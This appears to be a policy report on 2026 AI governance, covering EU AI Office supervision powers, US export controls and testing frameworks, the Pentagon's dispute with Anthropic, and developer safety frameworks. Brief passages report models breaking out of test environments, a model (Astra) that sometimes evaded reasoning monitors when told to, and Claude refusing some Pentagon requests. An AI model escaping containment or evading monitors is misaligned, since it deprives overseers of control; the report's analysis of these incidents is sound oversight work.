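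When the same developer makes an AI system and its underlying model, national authorities still supervise the system if it is part of a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, or if it is intended for running critical infrastructure. They also supervise systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions, and systems intended for use in the administration of justice. The table shows how this division would apply to some examples.

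| System | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The San Francisco company's chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office |
| The San Francisco company's tool for ranking job applicants | AI Office |
| The Lyon start-up's tool for ranking job applicants, built on the same model | French authority |
| A separate French employer's use of either ranking tool | French authority |
| The San Francisco company's safety software for a power grid | National authority |
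| An assistant built into a very large search engine | AI Office |

Officials in different cities would check the makers of the two ranking tools, even if the tools performed equally well. If those in Brussels and Paris interpreted the rules differently, the two competitors could face different standards in the same market. The Act's remedies are guidance, consultation and ultimately the EU's Court of Justice. The disagreement would fall short of fragmentation as long as these remedies could settle it.

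The Office also gained stronger inspection powers over the systems it supervises. Its staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms. If a company resists, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about $274,000 a day for the San Francisco company. Articles 91 to 93 give the Office no such right to enter premises when it investigates a model. It could therefore search the company's Dublin office because of its chatbot, but would have to request access to the underlying model. The law allows evidence from a search to be used only for purposes under the AI Act, which presumably include enforcing the rules for models, so this difference in powers may matter less than it seems. However, a search in Dublin would probably reveal little if the engineers and their records were in California.

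The Office still needs national help. It has to tell the national authority before it inspects a company, and if the company obstructs the inspection, that authority must call in the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the investigation is necessary. The Office must also give notice before it bans a system from a country's market.

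In return, a national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act. The Office then has four months to announce an investigation or explain why it won't open one. If it refuses, the national authority cannot take over the case, so the transfer centralises both the power to inspect a model and the power to stop it.

### What the member states defended

National governments had to approve this transfer through the Council of the EU, where their ministers vote. Twenty-one governments commented on a draft in February 2026, and the Council's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their replies. Seven opened with general comments, mostly about deadlines and a proposed ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

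Ireland asked the other member states to consider a German proposal to give countries more time to choose their supervisors, or a pause before the Commission began legal proceedings against those that were late. It also wanted the banking sector to be consulted if banks could not meet their deadline. Denmark thought extending deadlines should remain the main aim of the package. Estonia objected to shifting responsibility for AI training from companies to governments and the Commission.

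In these opening remarks, none of the seven opposed moving supervision to the AI Office. This is only a rough guide to their views, since governments often save objections for individual articles. But it suggests they cared more about having time to organise their own authorities than about keeping control of chatbots made by American developers.

Member states also protected their national programmes. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) let the Office set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new systems under official supervision, but required clear limits so that it would not overlap with national ones. It also left each country to decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in certain regulated products, such as vehicles, and to write the detailed rules for those tests. The final law kept both provisions, as well as national control over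 systems provided by police forces and banks, areas where countries already had experienced supervisors.

The Council approved the Omnibus on 29 June, so the member states took part in the decision to give up some of their powers. This is much as Bednar describes a structural safeguard working. American states have no equivalent, since California's governor, for example, cannot vote on the FRONTIER Act. The European safeguard protects governments as a group better than it protects any one of them, because a law like the Omnibus can pass without unanimity.

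### A plan, or a response to delay?

The Omnibus could be part of a plan to supervise AI centrally because models cross borders. Or the Commission may have gained power by default, because national governments failed to build their own authorities in time.

Most member states missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before that date. The Commission warned in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it might take legal action against those that missed the deadline. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points still covered only 8 of the 27 countries. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine countries had named both kinds of authority, twelve had made some progress and six had named none, according to the Future of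 Life Institute (2026).

The Commission proposed the Omnibus only three months after the deadline passed, which fits the idea of centralisation by default. But the legislators gave different reasons for different parts of the law. They cite late national authorities in recital 40 to justify postponing most rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. They explain the transfer to the AI Office in recitals 31 and 32, where they emphasise coherence, the reach of the systems, and the Commission's existing authority over models and large platforms.

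Official reasons can be self-serving, so the design of the transfer is better evidence of its purpose. The transfer applies to the nine countries that were ready as well as the six that had named nobody, and it will not lapse when the late countries catch up. The Lyon start-up's tool stays under French supervision whether or not French officials are ready. If lateness had been the main concern, the obvious remedy would have been to let the Office supervise all systems in an unready country until that country had its own authority, but the Omnibus does not provide for this.

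The original Act also counts against the default theory, because it gave the Commission authority over models more than a year before any country missed the deadline. The Commission is open about its long-term aim, describing the AI Office as "the foundation for a single AI governance system".

Economies of scale explain more of the new division than the fact that models cross borders. The Lyon start-up can also sell its tool in all 27 countries, yet France supervises the company. The AI Office already has to understand the San Francisco company's model, so it can check that company's chatbot with fairly little extra work, while a national authority would have to learn about the model first or ask the Office for help. The same reasoning applies to platforms, which the Commission already supervises under another law.

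Planning therefore better explains what moved to Brussels, although member states' lateness in setting up AI authorities may have made the move easier. A government without an authority has no officials who stand to lose work to Brussels. If many national authorities are still short of staff when the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, companies that want consistent decisions may ask the Commission to take over more systems, which would centralise authority further. Marcelin notes that researchers already expect national authorities to enforce the rules unevenly.

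### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August and began using them within weeks. Mondaq dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and dealt with the Office directly, which is some reason to prefer the earlier date.

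Some of the requests concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office.

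According to Mätzler, each document was titled "Simple request for information". The title could mislead a company, because a "simple request" about an AI system creates no duty to reply under the Omnibus, while Article 91 does require a reply for models.

In September the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal questions to several companies after incidents in which models broke out of their test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

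No evaluation under Article 92, corrective measure under Article 93 or fine under Article 101 appears to be public yet. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the absence of public action is weak evidence of reluctance. But the Office has so far relied on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further by using evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

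### Whether the Office can use its powers

The first reason for doubt is staffing. In July the Office had 145 people, a Commission official told Soares. The AI safety team, whose work includes evaluating models, had 38, and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Those teams must deal with the leading developers, more than 30 companies that are behind on their training-data summaries, and now a large group of AI systems. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the Office adequate resources but doesn't guarantee any money.

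Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement, accepts that the Office has limited resources and argues that it should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Office can also hire outside experts and consult the Scientific Panel. When it requests information, the developer does much of the initial work. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

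Concentrating on a few developers is sensible, but even the EU's maximum fine may not deter them if violations are hard to detect. Suppose the San Francisco company could skip a month of safety tests and avoid losing $33 million in sales, at the earlier rate of $1.1 million a day. The maximum fine of $60 million would deter it only if it saw at least a 55% chance of being caught and paying the full amount. If the chance were 5%, the fine would have to be $660 million, which is eleven times the maximum and a third of the company's annual revenue. Hiring a few dozen skilled evaluators could therefore deter violations more than raising the limit on fines.

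Hiring more evaluators would not remove American pressure on the AI Office. In July the Commission announced fines of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most frontier developers are American, so almost any serious decision by the AI Office could provoke a similar threat. European businesses that rely on the models might also oppose withdrawing one from the EU market, because they would lose a tool that their foreign competitors could still use.

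The Google case can also support the opposite conclusion. The Commission imposed the fines despite months of American criticism of its digital rules, and in September Google changed how it displays search results. The AI Office then sent its first requests weeks after Trump's threat. Democratic victories in November may have reduced the pressure, and EU officials have since renewed their push for a global AI agreement.

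The Commission's record against Google is better evidence that it will fine an AI developer than that it will remove a model from sale. A fine for favouring a company's own services in search results leaves those services running, while withdrawing a frontier model would immediately disrupt the developer's customers. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it will probably first try to make the developer's own commitments binding under Article 93. An American company could accept this more easily than a ban, and the Commission could still fine it for breaking those commitments.

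## The US government and the developers

US government testers need a developer's consent to evaluate its models, whereas the EU's AI Office can fine a developer that denies its evaluators access. Even so, federal officials have obtained a great deal from developers in 2026, partly by agreement and partly by using export and purchasing powers that Congress created for other purposes. They have clashed with developers over when companies may release models and how the Pentagon may use them.

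### From voluntary testing to Mythos

Federal testing of frontier models began as an exchange in which the companies got an outside assessment of their models and the government got to see those models before launch. Either side could withdraw, and neither had threatened consequences if the other did. CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and the office has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

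In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before such abilities spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's count, the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities by early June. No federal law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos from the public, so the company was using its own power to stop a release.

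The release changed minds in Washington quickly. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office met twice with companies and trade groups in late April and discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of the AI that federal, state and local governments use. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed ahead of guardrails. Hadas Gold of CNN reported that Mythos had helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review process. Mythos probably wasn't the only cause, since agreements with three large companies take time to negotiate and CAISI was already testing models. But it gave officials who wanted more testing a real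 example to cite.

No public evidence appears to show that federal officials helped choose the April partners. The news reports treat the restricted release as Anthropic's own decision. Officials may have advised the company privately, since it already had an agreement with CAISI, but the documented cases of officials deciding who could use a model date from June.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump nearly signed a stricter version of Executive Order 14409 in May. The White House had already invited AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want the government to slow down innovation.

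The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30. The San Francisco company's new model would bring in an extra $1.1 million a day, so a 90-day wait could cost the company $99 million in sales, a 30-day wait $33 million and a 14-day wait about $15 million. The cost would be lower if the company spent the time on tests it planned to run anyway.

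The order requires the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to design the framework in consultation with several others, including the Secretary of Commerce, whom the White House added after the May draft. It does not mention CAISI, the office with the most experience of testing frontier models, so CAISI has only an indirect say through its parent department, Commerce. In June, officials also told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

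Suppose the San Francisco company decides to take part and plans to give the model to a few software firms and hospitals on 1 May 2027. It would first ask whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. If the model qualified, the government could have access from 1 April. The company and the government would then choose the early users together.

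In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before the release to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before the public launch. Those partners would use the model to fix their own systems, so a long government review delays them too. Under the May draft, they could have waited three months.

Selecting partners jointly with developers also gives officials more power than testing models does, because they can favour one hospital chain or bank over its competitors for early access. The order gives no criteria for the choice beyond "secure innovation" and the protection of critical infrastructure.

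The developers' main protection is section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing. Section 5(c) limits that protection by stating that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If officials began treating the voluntary review as a condition of release, the San Francisco company could not sue them for breaking section 3(c). It would have to find some other law that they had broken.

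### Approval customer by customer

Section 3(c) did little to restrain the Commerce Department. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

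Officials then decided who could regain access to the models. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports, but his letter did not restore access to Fable 5. When Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later, Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The word "approve" fits poorly with an order that disclaims preclearance. Lutnick also said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of "future models", Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports.

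The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. OpenAI announced on 26 June that it would, although there was no formal order. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) describes a memo, obtained by The Information, in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities, but it is not public whether officials removed anyone from the list. Altman said on X that extensive testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

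OpenAI objected that limiting access keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, and said such limits should not become the long-term default. It still complied with the request, two weeks after Commerce had acted against a rival. Altman may have thought the request reasonable, since both OpenAI and the administration considered the model about as capable as Mythos. But OpenAI also knew, without needing a threat from the White House, that the government could act against it too.

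The two interventions came from different parts of the government, and developers told CNN they were unsure who was in charge. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, thinks officials should be able to recall dangerous models, but he called their approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

### A framework that only the participants can read

The framework that might have settled this confusion is secret. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it and would give details only to participating companies. Those companies include Anthropic,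 Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

Only one use of the framework seems to be well documented. According to CBS News, Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". His statement shows that the framework is in use but gives little indication of how strict it is. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results or say whether a review took place.

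Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a published benchmark of hacking skill could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. These reasons do not apply to the procedure. The San Francisco company could learn how long a review usually takes, who reads the results and how to contest a designation without learning anything useful about hacking.

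Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether developers have started waiting for official approval. If a company delays a model by three weeks, customers cannot tell whether its engineers found a fault or officials asked it to wait. Congress and the courts would have the same trouble telling whether a voluntary review had become a licensing requirement.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over the contract terms for Claude, its family of models. The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, but that September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance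 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose targets alone, and that surveillance on such a scale would threaten Americans' privacy. The Pentagon worried more about whether Claude would work when needed. According to the court record, as reported in the conservative site PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Claude refused some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a separate version, Claude Gov, that could handle more of this work. A later disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad deepened the Pentagon's doubts.

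In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could compromise government systems. He issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
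| Who can be a risk | An adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how the technology works |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | August 2026, against the government | September 2026, for the government by 2 to 1 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She found that they had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government and had no real basis for expecting it to sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

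The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. But Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use them to block work it considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor that is open about its restrictions.

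The majority said it did not disagree with the California ruling, because the statute in that case requires a bad motive and the one before the appeals court does not. This reconciles the two readings of procurement law, but the courts' views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court thought Anthropic had lost the work by refusing contract terms.

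The surviving designation only lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. An aircraft maker could not use Claude to write software for a fighter jet under a Pentagon contract, but could use it for an airliner. Other federal agencies can still buy the model, and the designation does not affect whether Anthropic can release models to the public.

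On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. In its petition, Anthropic says the majority considered any such lapse harmless because a response would not have changed his decision. That is a poor reason to excuse it, because it would let an official skip these steps whenever he had already made up his mind, which is when a company most needs a chance to respond.

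On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided yet. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts deny most such requests.

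### Is it voluntary if refusal is dangerous?

While officials were still drafting the framework, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that one open question was whether it would be truly voluntary. This can't be determined from the text of the June order alone, because the government has other ways to pressure a company that declines to take part.

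| Means | What it reaches | Does the developer have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreement | Tests before and after release | Yes |
| June framework | Up to 30 days' early access and the choice of partners | Yes |
| Export-control letter | Any use by foreign nationals | No |
| Supply-chain designation | Use in the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it | No |
| Federal Trade Commission action | Deceptive conduct, possibly including broken safety promises | No |

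Suppose joining the framework would cost the San Francisco company up to $33 million in lost sales. Anthropic's models were offline for about 19 days in June. A shutdown of that length would cost the company about $21 million, so on sales alone it would do better to refuse, even if it were sure that Commerce would retaliate. But an export-control letter need not have an end date. If the company feared a 120-day shutdown, joining would be cheaper if the chance of that shutdown were above one in four. If the company earned $200 million a year from the Pentagon and its contractors, a one-in-six chance of losing a year of that revenue would also be enough to make joining cheaper.

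A developer that refuses one department can't rule out that another will penalize it, even if no official makes an explicit threat. Maine, for example, lost federal money for feeding children because of a dispute about sport. There is no public evidence that Commerce acted against Anthropic in June because of the Pentagon dispute, and Amazon's report about Fable 5 gave Commerce a separate reason to act.

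Developers are therefore likely to keep participating in the reviews, but that would not make the division of authority stable. The government faces few consequences for going beyond section 3(c) as long as developers give in one at a time. OpenAI did so in June, when it had little reason to risk its own launch for a rival.

The government does lose something by intervening, however, much as the centre in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model loses its members' cooperation when it imposes undeserved fines. Commerce cut off Fable 5 after federal testers had reportedly approved it. If this happened often, developers would have less reason to show testers their models early and more reason to keep quiet about faults. Foreign customers also lost access to American models overnight and may want a supplier elsewhere.

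Developers have resisted the government more in court than during model testing. Anthropic won in California, and outsiders filed 15 briefs in the Washington case. A secret framework is a poor coordinating device, in de Figueiredo's sense, because only the companies that have read it can rally around it. Judges and voters have never seen it, so they can't object that officials have overstepped it.

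The White House accord of 29 September creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But a public promise can still acquire legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission might treat a company that broke one as having deceived its customers, according to the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which also criticizes the accord for not specifying when and how the government may intervene. The day after the signing, the commission revealed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over their disclosures and their containment of AI agents, according to the blog AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

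### Who should have the last word

The argument for government authority starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of Anthropic. Officials are also responsible for the country's security and see intelligence that companies don't. If a commander plans an operation around a model and it refuses a lawful task halfway through, soldiers bear the consequences of a private company's policy.

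That is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk. When a buyer and a seller can't agree on terms, the buyer usually goes elsewhere, and the Pentagon knew about Anthropic's usage policy when it began using the model. Extending the ban to contractors is easier to defend than it first appears, since their work ends up in the Pentagon's own systems. But the majority's reading could apply to any supplier whose product has limits that the customer dislikes. For example, a firm that sold the Pentagon drones that would not fly over hospitals would also be controlling how its technology worked. Anthropic warns that companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

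Supporters of a right to refuse also appeal to conscience. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that Catholic theologians and former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, have backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. The former officials argue that the company's position helps the United States keep its lead in AI. A company's conscience is a shakier idea than a person's, since its owners can sell the company or replace its managers. But the engineers who would have to build a surveillance tool do have consciences, and a company would find it harder to respect them if it could not refuse such work.

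A developer's refusal can also act as a check on the state. When the government demands "all lawful uses", the executive is the first to decide what is lawful, and its opinions on surveillance may stay classified for years. A developer that refuses makes the dispute public. This check is limited, because a rival can take the contract, and a developer could equally refuse work that most voters want. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump has used Anthropic's own warnings against it, pointing the court to the company's statements about the threat that frontier models pose to the world. The argument seems to be that if the models are that dangerous, their makers should not decide alone what happens to them.

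This last point is persuasive for model releases. A badly protected model can harm people who never bought it and had no say in its design, so someone other than the seller needs the power to block its release. The point carries less weight when the government is the customer. If the developer refuses, the Pentagon goes without one supplier's product for two kinds of work, and the people most exposed to a wrong decision may be those under surveillance. Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons are also partly a technical judgement, which is useful to the Pentagon in the same way that an air force benefits from knowing a manufacturer won't certify an aircraft above a certain altitude.

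### OpenAI's case for a compulsory test

OpenAI wants Congress to replace some of this bargaining with a legal duty. The day after Trump signed the order, it published "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) lists the plan's three parts as a national framework built on what the state laws have in common, a stronger CAISI, and a wider effort to prepare the government for AI's risks. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could not approve or block them, according to a CSO Online report reproduced on longform.social. The Institute for Security and Technology contrasts OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's proposal, made eight days later, that the government should be able to block or reverse a release.

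In September OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. By then OpenAI was also saying that companies should put safety first if they could not meet agreed standards without slowing down.

The San Francisco company currently risks losing customers to a rival that skips the voluntary test. A compulsory test would remove that risk, and each frontier developer would lose less by waiting because the others would have to wait too. A company can therefore sincerely want the rule and also profit from it.

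It is less clear what a test without a veto would achieve. Suppose CAISI found that users could easily get around the model's safeguards, and the company launched it anyway. Fear of public embarrassment might have deterred the company, but officials have told CAISI to pause its public reports. That leaves the Commerce Department, which could respond to the results with another export-control letter. OpenAI would then face much the same uncertainty as in June, even with its compulsory test. Congress could avoid this by giving Commerce a defined power to stop releases and ruling out other ways of blocking them, as the FRONTIER Act would.

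Critics suspect that large developers want rules that small ones can't afford to follow. AI Central argues that the September accord describes controls its signatories already have, so turning it into law would mainly burden mid-sized companies, independent researchers and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has called the labs' safety campaign a "moat". Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy also favors large developers, because only large companies have read the White House framework and officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

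The complaint about secrecy is hard to answer, since a start-up can't prepare for a review whose rules it has never seen. The complaint about cost is weaker, because government staff would run the test and the models are already very expensive to train. Delay is a bigger burden for small developers, because a large company can rely on income from its other products for 30 days, while a start-up with one model may be paying its staff with borrowed money.

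Exempting open-weight developers from testing would be a mistake because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it, and only a test before release can prevent harm. A fixed deadline for CAISI to finish its tests would help these developers more, especially if they could publish the model once the deadline passed without a finding against it.

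## Developers' safety frameworks and outside assessors

Congress has not enacted OpenAI's compulsory test, so developers still decide most releases under safety frameworks they write themselves. State laws and the EU's code of practice push large developers to publish these frameworks but leave most of the contents to the companies.

### How a framework governs a release

In most frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, tests new models against the threshold, and promises certain safeguards if a model crosses it. Someone then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also lists conditions for halting development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

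OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 went through all of these steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while California's law starts at 50 people or $1 billion.

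Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Those flaws might have been in its training data, so staff built a second test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. It also broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model.

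The safeguards included training Astra to refuse harmful requests, monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and initially limiting access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, advises on whether such safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

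For Critical models, the framework also required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that those safeguards were missing. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in a single announcement, it described the safeguards that Critical models need and judged that Astra had them.

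Whether this counts as a halt is open to interpretation. OpenAI can argue that it had new requirements in place before it resumed the large run, and that it did not formally class Astra as Critical until September. On a stricter reading, small training runs are development too. The delay set back work on OpenAI's most valuable models by weeks, so the framework had some effect. But OpenAI chose the date of the finding, wrote the standard and decided that Astra met it, all within 27 days.

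A second judgement was open to dispute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because in other tests it was less likely to break security rules in the first place.

### Who can stop a release and who can change the rules

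| | Anthropic, July 2026 version | OpenAI, April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Role of the board | Must approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' risks | Can reverse any decision |
| Who amends the framework | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | The chief executive or a designated person, on the advisory group's recommendation |
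| If a rival releases without safeguards | No general duty to hold back | May lower its own safeguards, on three conditions |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives oversight of the policy to an officer who is a member of staff. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the policy does not explain what happens if they disagree. When Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway, the board must approve, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's directors. This check is useful because a company racing its competitors will be tempted to use that argument.

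OpenAI's advisory group has less power. Under the company's framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive can go ahead without waiting for its advice. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this sort of arrangement with a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station stops the launch. OpenAI's board could still stop a release, but only if its members learned of the problem in time and were willing to overrule the chief executive.

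*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses alerts to warn staff when a model approaches a critical level of ability. A 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the decision on general release to Google's internal governance bodies. Google itself amends the framework, and warns that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. All three companies therefore make the final decision on release themselves and have left room to respond to rivals.

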